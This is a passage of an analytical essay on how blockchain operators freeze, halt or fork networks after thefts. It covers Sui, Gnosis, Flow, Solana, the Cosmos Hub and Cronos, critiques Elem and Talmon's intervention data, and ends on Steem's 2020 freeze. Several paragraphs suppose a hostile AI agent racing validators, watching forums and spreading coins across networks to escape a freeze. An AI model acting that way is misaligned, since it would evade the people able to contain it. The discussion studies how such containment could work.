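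Coinspeaker's *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty Post Balancer Hack Recovery Hard Fork* (2025) reported that operators who went long enough without upgrading might face slashing, a much larger fine taken from their stake. In Ethereum's design, slashing punishes contradictory votes, so an operator who was slow to upgrade would not normally be slashed, though one who tried to support both chains with the same key might be.

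The penalties make it expensive to be in a small minority. If 90 of 100 equal validators upgrade for a fork, the ten who refuse lose money for as long as they hold out. If only ten upgrade, those ten lose money instead, because the other 90 are still confirming blocks on the old chain. Each operator therefore has a reason to do what she expects most others to do, even if she dislikes it. An announcement from the network's main developers, with a date and a warning, can be enough to create that expectation.

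This makes it hard to tell how much support such a fork has. Schommers told The Defiant that validators had "a choice to exercise their collective power transparently". They did have a choice, but those who upgraded may have approved of the seizure or may only have wanted to keep earning rewards. Sui's vote is better evidence of opinion because validators could vote no without being fined.

On the forum, Lefteris Karapetsas, who founded the portfolio tracker Rotki, supported the fork, arguing that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". The user TheVoidFreak wanted a strict framework that nobody could depart from. Ignas had backed Berachain's halt but was more uneasy this time. Ignas asked whether the network would now fork after every hack or only after losses above some percentage of its deposits, and why that percentage. Ignas also worried that developers would take less care if they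 could count on a rescue, which is close to Buterin's objection to services that rely on Ethereum's community. But Ignas thought the soft fork in November had already done the damage to immutability.

Gnosis began to consider general criteria. At a community meeting in January 2026, its co-founder Friederike Ernst listed factors the team might weigh in future, including the type of exploit, how new it was, whether auditors had checked the code and how much of the network's money was affected. All of the factors concern hacked applications. Elem and Talmon then urged the community to set thresholds and weights for these factors and publish them before the next incident. Schommers hoped that eventually nobody would have the power to intervene.

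### The rollback Flow abandoned

In December 2025, an attacker created counterfeit tokens on Flow and extracted about $3.9 million before validators halted the network. The first proposal was to roll the chain back to before the attack. deBridge, which operates a bridge connected to Flow, criticized the plan.

A bridge is particularly exposed to a rollback because the rollback would reverse only one side of its accounts. Suppose that during the hours to be discarded, Anna sent 1,000 tokens from Flow to Ethereum through a bridge, and Ben sent 1,000 from Ethereum to Flow. The bridge paid Anna from its vault on Ethereum, and Ben's deposit refilled the vault.

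After a rollback, Anna has her 1,000 tokens on Flow again and still has 1,000 on Ethereum. Ben's tokens on Flow are gone, and the ones he started with are in the bridge's vault. If the bridge refunds Ben, nothing is left to back Anna's restored tokens. The bridge can only balance its accounts by persuading Anna to give the money back or by taking the loss itself.

A rollback would have left the attacker much better off than Ben. It would have erased any counterfeit tokens still on Flow, but it could not have recovered money already moved to other networks. It would have undone only the smaller part of the harm, and honest users would have lost hours of transactions.

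Flow dropped the rollback in favour of what it called an "Isolated Recovery". Its validators kept the existing ledger and restricted 1,060 addresses linked to the exploit, fewer than one account in 10,000. The network's Community Governance Council then destroyed the counterfeit tokens, within limits the validators had authorised, according to Elem and Talmon.

The recovery was more precise than a rollback, but it may still have affected people other than the thief, since counterfeit tokens can pass through exchanges and innocent buyers. Flow's case also shows that a network can act against stolen or forged money after it has spread. Ethereum could limit its seizure in 2016 because the ether had not moved, whereas Flow dealt with more than a thousand addresses.

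deBridge's objections did not put an end to rollbacks. Cronos and Harmony both carried one out in August 2026, although Harmony was one of the networks that Bybit had found could already freeze individual addresses. Core, whose governing body is called Core DAO, chose a "forward-only" fork the following month. It changed the rules from that point on and left the existing blocks in place, so businesses that had relied on recent transactions did not have to unwind them.

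### What a search of 166 networks found and missed

Sui's freeze prompted Bybit's security lab to look for freezing functions in 166 networks that the exchange supports. It found them in 16. Five of these, including BNB Chain and VeChain, had blacklists written into their software. Ten, including Sui, used settings files, and only HECO stored its list on the chain.

Most of the 19 networks that could easily add such a function use software from the Cosmos project, which already has a list of system accounts that cannot receive ordinary payments. Developers could add a hacker's address to that list, but this would require a hard fork and some extra code. Bybit found no Cosmos network that had done this.

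The lab used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1, because there was too much code to read by hand. Researchers tested instructions on Sui's code until the model reliably found the freezing function, then used the same instructions on the other networks and checked the results manually. The checks showed that the model had mistaken a feature on the Symbol network, which lets users refuse payments from particular senders, for a power to freeze accounts. They also turned up freezing code for Plume that the researchers had at first overlooked because it was stored separately from the main software, but Plume is missing from both of the report's lists.

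The larger problem is that existing code does not reliably show what operators will do in a crisis. Berachain, Sonic and Flow were among the 166 networks, but Bybit put none of them in either group. All three restricted accounts in November or December 2025. BNB Chain and VeChain had also added their blacklists only after a theft. The 16 networks are best understood as those that had already prepared for a freeze or carried one out, and the number that could carry one out is certainly higher.

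Aptos, which shares a programming language with Sui, added a similar filter on 4 July 2025, six weeks after the Cetus theft. Bybit's account records no comparable attack on Aptos during those weeks, so its developers most likely saw the function work on Sui and wanted to have it ready.

Arbitrum was in the group of 19. It processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum, and it has a Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over the network's software. In April 2026 the council froze over 30,000 ether linked to a theft from KelpDAO, a restaking service (Miller, 2026, *Implications of Arbitrum's ETH Freeze Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*). Ethereum's validators did not have to agree to the freeze, so an account on a network built on top of Ethereum can be much easier to freeze than one on Ethereum itself.

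### Victims, addresses and people to persuade

The best-documented of these thefts all hurt people who already used the network, and none of these networks intervened to help an outsider. The thieves took users' deposits from Cetus and BEX, and VeChain's thief stole from its foundation. On BNB Chain, the attacker obtained 2 million coins that nobody had deposited, at the expense of everyone who held BNB. The developers and validator operators had customers, investments or a reputation to protect.

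The operators also knew which addresses to act against, because a theft leaves a public record of where the money went. Validators on Sui could vote to seize the contents of two accounts without knowing who owned them, because nobody seriously disputed that the money was stolen. Operators could still make mistakes about how to stop the money, as Sonic's freeze showed, but not about which accounts held it.

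Finally, these networks either had few people to persuade or had an easy way to get the rest to comply. BNB Chain's team could contact its validators individually, and Arbitrum needed only a committee's agreement. Gnosis Chain relied on a deadline and the prospect of lost income. Berachain's validators agreed within hours, but the network could not restart until a handful of server companies had installed the new software.

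## Whole-network halts on Solana and elsewhere

To act against one account, a network's operators must be able to coordinate and must want to single somebody out. Responding to the thefts on smaller networks required both, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Solana's history separates them better, because its operators have coordinated repeatedly without trying to stop a particular user. They have organised a restart after each of the network's seven outages since 2020 and have repaired it in secret at least twice.

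### Six outages in two and a half years

*A Complete History of Solana Outages*, published by Helius, a company that runs servers for Solana apps, attributes five of the seven outages to software bugs and two to floods of transactions. The first outage, in December 2020, lasted about six hours, and the other six lasted roughly 62 hours in total.

| Date | Time offline | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 17 hours | Bots flood the network during a token sale |
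| April–May 2022 | 8 hours | Bots flood the network to buy new digital collectibles |
| June 2022 | 4½ hours | A bug lets some transactions run twice |
| September–October 2022 | 8½ hours | A validator produces duplicate blocks, and a bug stops others from agreeing on a branch |
| February 2023 | Almost 19 hours | A validator's faulty software sends out an enormous block |
| February 2024 | Almost 5 hours | A bug traps validators in an endless loop |

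In September 2021, Grape Protocol sold new tokens through the exchange Raydium, and bots competing to buy them sent some Solana validators more than 300,000 transactions a second. Validators also used transactions to vote on blocks, so the bots' traffic crowded out their votes and the network stopped confirming anything. Solana Foundation's *9-14 Network Outage Initial Overview* (2021) called this "in effect, a denial of service attack", though the bots were trying to buy tokens, which the outage prevented.

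Solana's June 2022 outage began when some validators accepted a repeated transaction and others rejected it, so neither group could gather two thirds of the votes. In February 2024, the software got stuck preparing an old program to run. The transaction that triggered the fault was already in a block, so every validator running the affected version got stuck when it processed that block. Those validators held over 95% of the stake. Developers had found the bug a week earlier on a test network but had not yet released the fix.

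The remedies Helius lists apply to everyone, so nobody had to decide which accounts belonged to bots, though the bots would have been natural targets for a blacklist. Developers limited how fast validators could forward transactions and later let users pay extra for priority. Metaplex, whose software ran the collectibles sales, began charging 0.01 SOL (Solana's coin) for each invalid purchase attempt. Bots lost over 426 SOL in the first few days, or more than 42,000 failed attempts, and the spam stopped.

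Solana has been much more reliable since. By August 2026, it had gone 30 months without a network-wide outage (Solana Compass, 2026). That month, a routing failure disconnected about 90 validators for 33 minutes. EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026) reported that the affected stake was about 4.5 percentage points short of the one-third that would have stopped blocks from becoming final.

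### Getting a thousand operators back online

In all these outages, the chain stopped by itself because the software could not continue safely. Restarting it required people to make choices that the software could not make.

Most operators have alarms that go off as soon as blocks stop. They agree in a public Discord channel on a slot to restart from, and someone then circulates instructions. In the spring of 2022, according to The Block's *Solana restarted after seven-hour outage caused by surge of transactions* (2022), one validator shared a Google document with instructions for the rest to restart from slot 131,973,970.

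The instructions also specify which software to run. *Solana Mainnet-Beta Cluster Restart 25 February 2023 v2* (2023), the instructions for the longest outage, told operators to install version 1.13.6, an older release known to be stable, and to check their copy of the ledger against a fingerprint of the correct one so that nobody would restart from a different state. Each machine then loaded the ledger as of slot 179,526,403 and waited for the required 80% of the stake.

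Any of these stages can cause delay. In 2022 the network was offline for eight hours, but the restart took less than an hour and a half once operators had agreed on a copy of the ledger. In December 2020, operators spent most of the time waiting for enough stake to return. The September 2021 restart involved more than a thousand operators of validators and other servers, according to Jump Crypto (2021). They had to do it twice because the first attempt exposed another bug, in which a figure for the total stake grew too large for a 64-bit number, much like the sums in Bitcoin's 2010 overflow.

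Solana's operators already had plenty of experience restarting the network when it failed in February 2024. IsDown's *Outage in Solana* (2024), which preserves the official status messages, puts the failure at about 09:53 UTC and the first new blocks at 14:57, after operators had installed a new software version and restarted.

Laurence Smith, a strategist at ConsenSys, which makes Ethereum software and so has a stake in a rival network, told Fortune (2024) that the danger of centralization is that "one party controls everything", including when to turn the network on or off. The outage does not quite fit that description, because nobody turned Solana off and the owners of hundreds of separate machines had to restart it. But whoever prepares the new software for a restart has unusual influence. If that software contained a blacklist along with the repair, operators who objected would have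 to delay the restart or write their own version while everyone waited.

### Patches sent in private

On 5 August 2024, an outside researcher told engineers at Anza about a flaw that could have brought Solana down again. Anyone could have written a malformed program that crashed each validator that tried to run it, until the network halted.

If the fix had been released in the usual way, an attacker could have compared the old and new code, then found and exploited the flaw before most validators had upgraded. Anza's *Agave Network Patch* (2024) explains that developers instead privately contacted the operators with the most stake. In the first message, they said only that a serious flaw existed and that instructions would follow at a set time.

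Operators had good reason to suspect such a message, since a thief might send the same thing, so well-known developers posted its hash on their public accounts. Recipients could hash their own message and check that the result matched, while outsiders learned nothing from the posted hash.

The patch went out at 14:00 UTC on 8 August. By 20:00, validators with over two thirds of the stake had installed it, and the developers made the flaw public. Blockworks' *Solana confronts another security hurdle amid a history of outages* noted that over 70% of the stake was protected seven minutes after the public alert. That figure overstates how fast the operators acted, because the largest had been preparing since the day before.

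Developers did much the same in April 2025. A flaw in a feature for confidential payments would have let an attacker create unlimited amounts of certain tokens or take them from any account. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, the Foundation and Jito, another software developer, started contacting operators at about 18:00 UTC on 17 April, found five hours later that they needed a second patch, and had more than two thirds of the stake protected by about 20:00 the next day. They told the public an hour later.

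A similar flaw turned up in June, but this time the developers did not need validators for the urgent step. According to Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025), a small group who jointly held the keys to the token program switched off confidential transfers within a day of the flaw being reported. They then publicly asked validators to install new software, which disabled the faulty component on 19 June. The shutdown affected few people because hardly anyone used confidential transfers.

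The secrecy of the August 2024 repair led people to question how decentralized Solana was. Dan Albert, the Solana Foundation's executive director, replied that it was "important not to confuse centralization with the ability to coordinate". He said that the network's block-producing nodes, about 1,500 in all, were run by almost as many people, who had cooperated voluntarily.

Albert is right that a private message is not an order. But the number of machines matters less than he implies, because votes are weighted by stake. EconoTimes, citing researchers at the investment firm Fidelity, reported that about 20 validator identities held more than a third of Solana's stake in the third quarter of 2026, and one operator may have several identities. Someone who wanted a freeze on Solana could start by contacting perhaps 18 or so operators.

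Those conversations would probably matter a great deal, because a general appeal seems to move operators much more slowly than a personal message with a set time. In January 2026, Solana's developers publicly urged all validators to install version 3.0.14, which they said contained critical patches. Tsentsura (2026), in *Solana Validators Lag On Critical Update As 42% Abandon Network*, found that only 18% of the stake had moved to it about a day later. The announcement had given no details, but Anza's *January 2026* (2026) later described one flaw that could crash validators and another that could interfere with their votes.

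### The Cosmos Hub stops on purpose

In June 2024, a bug in an upgrade took down the Cosmos Hub, the original network of the Cosmos project, for about four hours, according to CryptoSlate's *Major v17 update causes 4-hour Cosmos Hub downtime, ATOM token stable*. On 30 November 2026, validators deliberately halted the network while its software was working normally.

Cosmos Labs, which develops the Cosmos Hub's software, asked every validator to shut down after learning of a critical flaw that nobody had yet exploited. The chain stopped at about 23:00 UTC. Pingoru's *Cosmos Hub validator paused during network-wide emergency chain halt* (2026) reproduces a notice explaining the plan from Figment, a company that runs validators. Cosmos Labs would publish the repaired software only after validators with at least 67% of the voting power had stopped, and the restart would follow eight hours later.

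The plan asked for about twice the voting power needed to halt the Hub, presumably to guard against validators coming back too early. Once the chain was down, an attacker could have studied the fix but would have had no running network to attack.

The Hub's developers had relied on private patches before. To fix a flaw in September 2024, they chose about a third of the validators to upgrade first, enough to stop the rest from confirming a block that exploited it. Those validators could also have colluded to exclude someone, and *Security advisory ICS-2024-002 and Gaia v19.2.0 patch retrospective* mentions a precaution the organisers took against collusion.

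A later patch required even more trust from operators. The release notes for *Gaia v25.3.1* told them to install a prebuilt binary whose source code the developers were still withholding, and to rely on several people who had vouched for it online. Validators with over two thirds of the voting power had already installed it.

When developers distribute a patch privately, the chain keeps running and remains vulnerable until enough operators have installed it. *Cosmos EVM Flaw Exploited* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that attackers used a flaw in related software on six networks in August 2026, after Cosmos Labs had confirmed that every network running the software was vulnerable. This risk may be why the developers preferred a halt in November, though they did not disclose what the flaw was.

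A halt removes the exposure but disrupts every user. Pingoru's *Cosmos Hub (ATOM) Network Halt* (2026) records that the custodian BitGo warned customers it could not process any transaction in ATOM, the Hub's coin. CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026) reported that the exchange Gemini suspended deposits and withdrawals, and that developers had scheduled the restart for 11:00 UTC on 1 December, twelve hours after the halt. This was the Hub's second emergency stop in three months. The first, described in Toon's *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (2026), lasted over a day and was a response to a theft.

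### Liquid's fixed federation

Liquid, a network whose coins represent bitcoins held in reserve, also stopped in September 2026 after somebody withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoins (about $320 million) without authorisation. The withdrawal carried the message "we are whitehats. contact us on chain". According to White in *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network*, the halt disabled the nodes that move coins between Liquid and Bitcoin. Blockstream, the network's developer, also asked exchanges to pause deposits and withdrawals of Liquid's coins, which closed off another way of cashing out.

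Liquid is weak evidence about permissionless networks because only a fixed federation of known members runs it and can produce its blocks. Those members could stop the network. The case is more useful for showing that exchanges can help contain stolen coins, whoever runs the chain.

### A repair with no losers

Solana and the Cosmos Hub are stronger evidence that developers can reach the operators of a permissionless network and get most of them to act within hours. Developers can even do this privately, which would be useful against an AI agent that could read every public forum and move its money at the first sign of trouble.

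The operators had an easy decision, though, because a crash or a flood of forged tokens would have cost them their rewards and much of the value of their stake. Security firms could read the Solana patches and confirm that they did what the developers said. People complained about the secrecy of the repairs, but no honest user wanted the flaws to stay.

An order to exclude an account would be harder to agree on. It would harm at least one party, and some operators would object on principle even if they disliked the target. Operators would also have to accept a claim about who controlled the account, which an auditor could not check by reading code. Solana's record contains no example of validators making such a decision, and its response to the bots suggests developers would rather change the rules for everyone when they can.

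Validators could halt the whole network without singling anyone out, but after the restart the agent would still have its coins unless the new software singled it out by freezing them. When the Cosmos Hub halted, users could expect it to return within about twelve hours and to be safer. Validators who halted a chain because of an agent could not promise users a restart time or a safer network until they had agreed on what to do about the agent's account.

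## How fast interventions come and how much escapes first

A freeze or halt saves only the money still on the network when it takes effect. Elem and Talmon have made the broadest attempt to measure how quickly people intervene, and they find that speed depends heavily on who has to agree.

### Who acts, and on how much

The paper sorts interventions by scope, meaning how much of the system they affect, and authority, meaning who can trigger them. Authority can lie with a fixed group of key holders whose signatures are enough, a council with a limited mandate, or a vote, which can be a formal ballot or broad agreement among operators and users. The table gives an example of each combination.

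| Scope | Key holders | Council | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | BNB Chain's halt, 2022 | Poly Network's response to a $611 million theft, 2021 | Ethereum's fork over The DAO, 2016 |
| Asset (one coin or token) | Tether's freeze of $182 million of its stablecoin, 2026 | Gnosis bridge board's block on withdrawals, 2025 | Destruction of tokens stolen from Yearn, 2025 |
| Protocol (one application) | Balancer's pause of some of its pools, 2025 | Aave guardians' power to pause the whole lending service | MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, since retired |
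| Module (one feature) | Compound's price-feed pauses, 2021 | Aave guardians' power to pause a single market | MakerDAO's response to a stablecoin's fall, 2023 |
| Account | Sonic's freeze, 2025 | StakeWise's recovery of $20.7 million, 2025 | Sui's seizure, 2025 |

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. BNB Chain's halt counts as an action by key holders, although its team had to contact validators one by one, while similar coordination on Poly Network counts as a council's work. Interventions in the sample are most common at the level of a single application, so the times for key holders probably describe companies pausing their own software more than operators stopping a network.

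### From 705 incidents to 52

Elem and Talmon began with 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They excluded 10 economic collapses, such as that of the exchange FTX, and 94 other cases, such as phishing, in which no emergency power would have helped. The remaining 601 were technical exploits, with losses of $9.6 billion. Somebody used an emergency power in 130 of them.

Those 130 cases account for $7.51 billion of the losses, an average of about $58 million each, compared with about $4.4 million for the other 471. Large thefts are evidently much more likely to provoke a response, so a thief who took small sums from many places might never face one.

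For 52 interventions, the records were good enough to verify the timing, the authority and the result:

| Who acted | Cases | Median time | Average success | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The table is not straightforward evidence that slower methods work better, because its 87.8% is an average of five percentages rather than the share of votes that succeeded. The five are 100% each for Ethereum's fork, Gnosis Chain's fork and MakerDAO's response, 73% for Sui and 66% for VeChain. Sui's figure matches the share of the stolen money that validators froze.

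None of the five cases required a vote to stop money that was still moving. In the four thefts, the money was already stuck or frozen, and in the fifth case, MakerDAO was responding to a fall in a stablecoin's price. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that these cases are few and mixed, and that their success is closer to recovery than to containment. The figure therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a vote could stop a theft in progress.

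The averages also make interventions look more effective than they usually are. Measures against a whole application or network saved 40.4% on average, but the median was only 10%, because a few near-complete rescues pulled the average up. For measures against accounts or single features, the average was 43.5% and the median 25.8%. These narrower measures were also slightly quicker, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 114. The paper cautiously concludes that targeting a measure more narrowly does not seem to make it less effective, and the caution is reasonable for a sample this small.

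The paper measures response times from the first credible alert rather than from the theft. This method would exclude the six days that passed before anyone noticed the theft of $625 million from the Ronin network's bridge in March 2022. The paper also gives a response time of about 30 days for Gnosis Chain's hard fork, although the fork came 49 days after the Balancer theft.

Some thefts are hard to notice. In August 2026, attackers robbed six networks, including MANTRA, through the Cosmos software flaw. Rekt's *Mantra* traced about 600 million of the stolen tokens to a burn address, an account meant to hold coins that nobody will ever spend. The exploit changed MANTRA's total supply by a single indivisible unit, according to The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug* (2026), so an alarm that watched for counterfeit coins would not have detected it.

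A quick response can also fail. Sonic's freeze came within two hours, but the attacker still got away with 78.5% of the money.

### Pricing an emergency power

Elem and Talmon offer a formula to help designers choose among these powers before an attack:

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

The sum runs over every kind of event that might happen in the period. The terms are:

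- m: the design, meaning a particular emergency power and the people who can trigger it
- h: a kind of event, such as a bridge theft
- CentralizationCost(m): the value the network loses because the power exists, even if nobody uses it
- Pr[h]: the probability of event h
- Time(m): how long the design takes to contain an event
- DamageRate(h): the loss per minute until then
- BlastRate(m): the harm that using the power does to uninvolved people

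The paper estimates the centralization cost as the coins' market value, times the percentage by which the power lowers that value, times (1 − s), where s is the community's average sentiment, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (supportive).

In this invented example, a network's coins are worth $1 billion, its users trade $144 million a day, and sentiment is neutral. There is a 20% chance of one theft this year, which would drain $200,000 a minute. In one design, key holders can freeze an account in 30 minutes, but distrust of them lowers the coins' value by 0.5%. In the other, a council can halt the chain in 90 minutes, and distrust lowers the coins' value by 0.2%.

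| | Key holders freeze an account | Council halts the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Centralization cost | $5 million | $2 million |
| Loss if there is a theft | 30 × $200,000 = $6 million | 90 × $200,000 = $18 million |
| Disruption if there is a theft | About zero | $0.1 million |
| Expected cost | 5 + 0.2 × 6 = $6.2 million | 2 + 0.2 × 18.1 = $5.6 million |

The council is the better choice unless the chance of a theft rises above about 25%. Above that level, the key holders are better, because the losses they prevent by acting faster outweigh the harm from their unpopularity.

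The $0.1 million for disruption comes from a second formula in the paper, which multiplies the affected share of the network by daily trading volume and divides by 1,440, the number of minutes in a day. A further multiplier, set to 1 here, reflects how strongly the community dislikes intervention. The result is one minute's worth of trading, but the main formula includes it only once, however long the halt lasts.

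Elem and Talmon defend counting disruption only once by arguing that a three-hour pause is not three times as destructive as a one-hour pause, and that multiplying disruption by Time(m) would make a three-day vote look 144 times as destructive as a half-hour response. They are right about the second point, because Time(m) is the wait before the measure takes effect. But the model has no term for how long the halt then lasts.

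In the example, if each minute of the halt counts as a $100,000 loss, the council's advantage disappears after half an hour. A 24-hour halt would raise its expected cost to $34.4 million. Real halts have lasted that long, as the Cosmos Hub's did in September 2026. The $34.4 million figure is too high, since many users would trade the next day. But even if only a tenth of the delayed trading were a real loss, the council's expected cost would be about $8.5 million, well above the key holders' $6.2 million.

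Another, smaller error is that the formula as written counts disruption even for the "no incident" event, which has no damage. The example avoids this by counting disruption only when there is a theft.

A more serious problem is the assumption that money drains steadily until someone intervenes, which doesn't fit fast attacks. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* reports that thieves took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on Solana, in twelve minutes on 1 April 2026. Key holders who needed the median half hour to intervene would have been too late to protect the vaults and could only have tried to stop the thieves from getting away with the money.

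The paper recommends treating the costs as "structured thinking tools" rather than quantities anyone can measure confidently. Designers who use the formula this way have to state what they are giving up for speed.

### A test read backwards

Elem and Talmon also fit a power law to the losses, in which a few enormous thefts account for most of the total. They check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between the data and the curve. The gap is 0.150, or 15 percentage points, with p < 0.001, and they interpret this as confirming the fit.

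In a goodness-of-fit test, a small p-value normally means that data like these would be very unlikely if the fitted curve were correct. Fewer than one in a thousand samples of 601 losses would show a gap wider than about 8 points by chance alone. So the test as reported counts against the power law.

The practical conclusion still holds because it is based on a count of incidents, fewer than 50 of which account for about 80% of the losses. Other lopsided distributions could produce the same concentration.

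The evidence on community sentiment is thinner. VADER, a program that scores the tone of text, gave 271 posts an average score of +0.028, and the authors say this validates their claim that approval lowers the cost of an emergency power. But tone alone can't validate that claim. Testing it would require comparing coin price changes on networks with and without such powers. VADER may also struggle to distinguish anger at a thief from anger at a freeze, and only three of the posts concern Gnosis Chain's fork.

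### Four thefts

Individual cases give a better idea of how much gets away. The table compares four in which operators stopped a thief partway.

| Case | Taken | Left before the stop | Share | Theft to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | $566 million | About $100 million | 18% | Not given |
| Sui, May 2025 | $223 million | About $61 million | 27% | Not given |
| Cronos, August 2026 | $120.4 million | $8.3–9.2 million | 7–8% | 103 minutes |
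| Neutron and Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | $9.5 million | $1.8 million | 19% | Not given |

The figures for BNB Chain come from Blockworks. Those for the attack on Neutron, a network connected to the Cosmos Hub, come from Toon and from White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. Containing the theft took two halts. Halting Neutron trapped an estimated $5 million, and halting the Hub trapped coins worth another $2.2 million that the attacker had already moved there.

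In all four cases, more than 70% of the money stayed within reach of the intervention. But these cases make interventions look more effective than they are, because they include only thefts that somebody managed to interrupt. They leave out thefts like the $1.5 billion taken from Bybit, for which nobody halted Ethereum.

Only Cronos, a network backed by the company Crypto.com, has a public record precise enough to show how long each stage took. An attacker inflated the price of a little-traded token and used it as collateral to borrow everything available on Tectonic, the network's largest lending market. The times below are from Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026), except for the discovery time, which is from The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026), and the restart time, which is from Cronos's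 own announcement (2026).

| Time on 30 August (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:49:39 | One transaction empties nine lending markets |
| 12:52:54 | The attacker starts sending money out through a bridge |
| About 13:25 | The Cronos team notices the attack |
| 14:31:24 | The last batch leaves |
| 14:32:47 | Validators halt the chain |
| 23:49:01 | The chain restarts from a point before the attack |

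The theft took a single transaction, and the first money began to leave about three minutes later. The team noticed after roughly half an hour and took more than another hour to stop the chain. If the money left at a steady pace, about a third of what escaped had gone before the team noticed, and the rest went while people organised the halt.

The rollback returned the $111 million still on Cronos. It also returned $5 million in collateral to the attacker, because that money had arrived before the restart point. It could not recover the money on Ethereum, and by 3 September the attacker had sent almost all of that through Tornado Cash.

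### When the target is a program

The Cronos validators saved over 90% of the money mainly because the attacker moved it off the chain slowly. Bitquery traced $8.3 million that went to Ethereum over about 98 minutes, or roughly $84,000 a minute. At that pace, moving all $120.4 million would have taken about a day. Half of the money was in a trading pool when the chain stopped.

Bitquery concludes that a person carried out the attack by hand, because the attacker adjusted and retried a failed transaction. A program with many exits prepared in advance might have worked much faster. At ten times the pace, about $83 million would have escaped in the same period, or 69% of the total. Bridges would limit this, because each can pay out only as much as it holds on the other side.

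An AI agent could therefore gain a lot by moving fast, but only up to the capacity of the available exits. It could also start earlier, as the Cronos attacker did by rehearsing with small sums for twelve days while nobody intervened. An agent that spread its coins over several networks during such a period would not have to race the validators. After the KelpDAO theft in April 2026, Arbitrum's council spent two days preparing a freeze and caught about 29% of the thief's ether, according to index.vn's *KelpDAO exploiter moves 75,701 ETH to mainnet, begins routing $175M to Bitcoin*. The council had no power over the rest because it was on Ethereum.

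Defenders can also automate their response. During the Balancer theft, a monitoring service detected the attack and the team paused the newer pools in time. The attack succeeded in older pools, where the power to pause had expired. Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, drops any transaction that breaks rules applications have written in advance. Elem and Talmon give the example of a rule that a healthy loan cannot become liable to forced sale within one transaction.

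An automatic on-chain rule removes the delay, but only for harms that someone has described beforehand. It would not stop an AI agent from making ordinary payments with coins it had earned. To stop those, people would first have to decide that the agent was dangerous, and on-chain automation would not speed up that decision.

Better records would show how much speed matters. For each incident, researchers would need the times of the first hostile transaction, the first transfer out, the first alert, the decision to intervene and the stop, along with how much money had left by each point. They would also need the same record for thefts in which nobody intervened, and the capacity of the bridges the thief could have used. With enough cases, they could estimate how much more money escapes with each minute of delay and whether the thief's speed or the bridges' capacity usually limits the amount.

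Rollbacks make such records harder to keep. The attacker's transactions no longer exist on Cronos, but Bitquery could reconstruct the theft because it had copied the chain up to four seconds before the halt.

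## Steem and Hive in 2020, when the target fought back

In February 2020, the operators of Steem, a blockchain for blogging and social media, froze a large stake that Justin Sun had just acquired. Unlike most people whose coins operators have frozen or seized, Sun had significant power over the operators themselves. Eight days later, his side voted out all the leading operators and lifted the freeze.

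### Thirty votes for every coin

Steem's best-known application was Steemit, a site resembling Reddit that paid users in the network's coin, STEEM, for popular posts. The network used delegated proof of stake, in which coin holders elect the validators, called witnesses on Steem. At any time, 21 witnesses took turns adding blocks, one every three seconds. Voters filled 20 of the seats, and the last one rotated among the runners-up.

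Changing the rules required the approval of 17 witnesses. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, by Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, points out that such a committee can blacklist accounts, reverse confirmed transactions and replace an account's key. In November 2018, 16 of the 21 block producers on EOSIO, a similar network, approved a new key for an account whose ownership was disputed.

Holders had to stake STEEM to vote, and unstaking returned the coins in 13 weekly instalments. They could vote for up to 30 candidates or let a proxy vote for them. Each chosen candidate received votes equal to the holder's full stake, so somebody with 100 staked coins could give 100 votes to each of 30 candidates.

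Under this rule, the largest united bloc can win every elected seat, even if it holds a minority of the coins. Suppose that voters have 100 coins between them:

| Voters | Coins | Candidates they support | Votes for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United bloc | 40 | Its own 20 | 40 |
| Group A | 20 | A different 20 | 20 |
| Group B | 20 | A different 20 | 20 |
| Group C | 20 | A different 20 | 20 |

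The bloc's candidates take all 20 seats, and the holders of the other 60 coins elect nobody. If seats were proportional to stake, the bloc would get eight. The three groups can beat it only by all voting for the same 20 candidates, each of whom would then have 60 votes, and the bloc would win no seats.

### A promise outside the code

Steemit Inc., the company that launched Steem, had mined a large share of the coins at the beginning, when it had an advantage over everyone else. Users called this the "ninja-mined" stake. The company had said for years that it would spend the coins on developing the network and attracting users, and would not vote with them, but the software did not enforce these commitments.

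The sale of Steemit Inc. to the TRON Foundation became public on 14 February 2020. Sun ran the foundation and had founded TRON, which, like Steem, used delegated proof of stake. *65 MILLION FROZEN STEEM*, a post on Steemit, put the company's stake at about 65 million of 374 million coins, or 17%. The next largest voter had about 10 million. In *The Case For the Temporary Soft Fork*, supporters of a freeze warned that the stake was still big enough to override all the current witnesses and force through a hard fork.

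The witnesses acted before Sun had cast a vote. One of them wrote in *Wolf Witness Statement* (2020) that a majority had adopted soft fork 0.22.2 at 22:00 UTC on 23 February. It froze five of the company's accounts by refusing twelve kinds of transaction, including votes, transfers and withdrawals of staked coins. In a joint *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, the witnesses described the freeze as temporary and reversible, and as a way to write a "good-faith agreement" into code.

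The ban on voting enforced the company's promise, but the ban on transfers went beyond it, because the company would have had to move the coins to spend them on development. One commenter thought the transfer ban unnecessary, since unstaking took 13 weeks and would have given plenty of warning. Others replied that even the first instalments would be dangerous, and the numbers support them. The company could have withdrawn 5 million coins a week, so within two weeks it could have matched the largest other voter's stake by restaking the coins in a new account.

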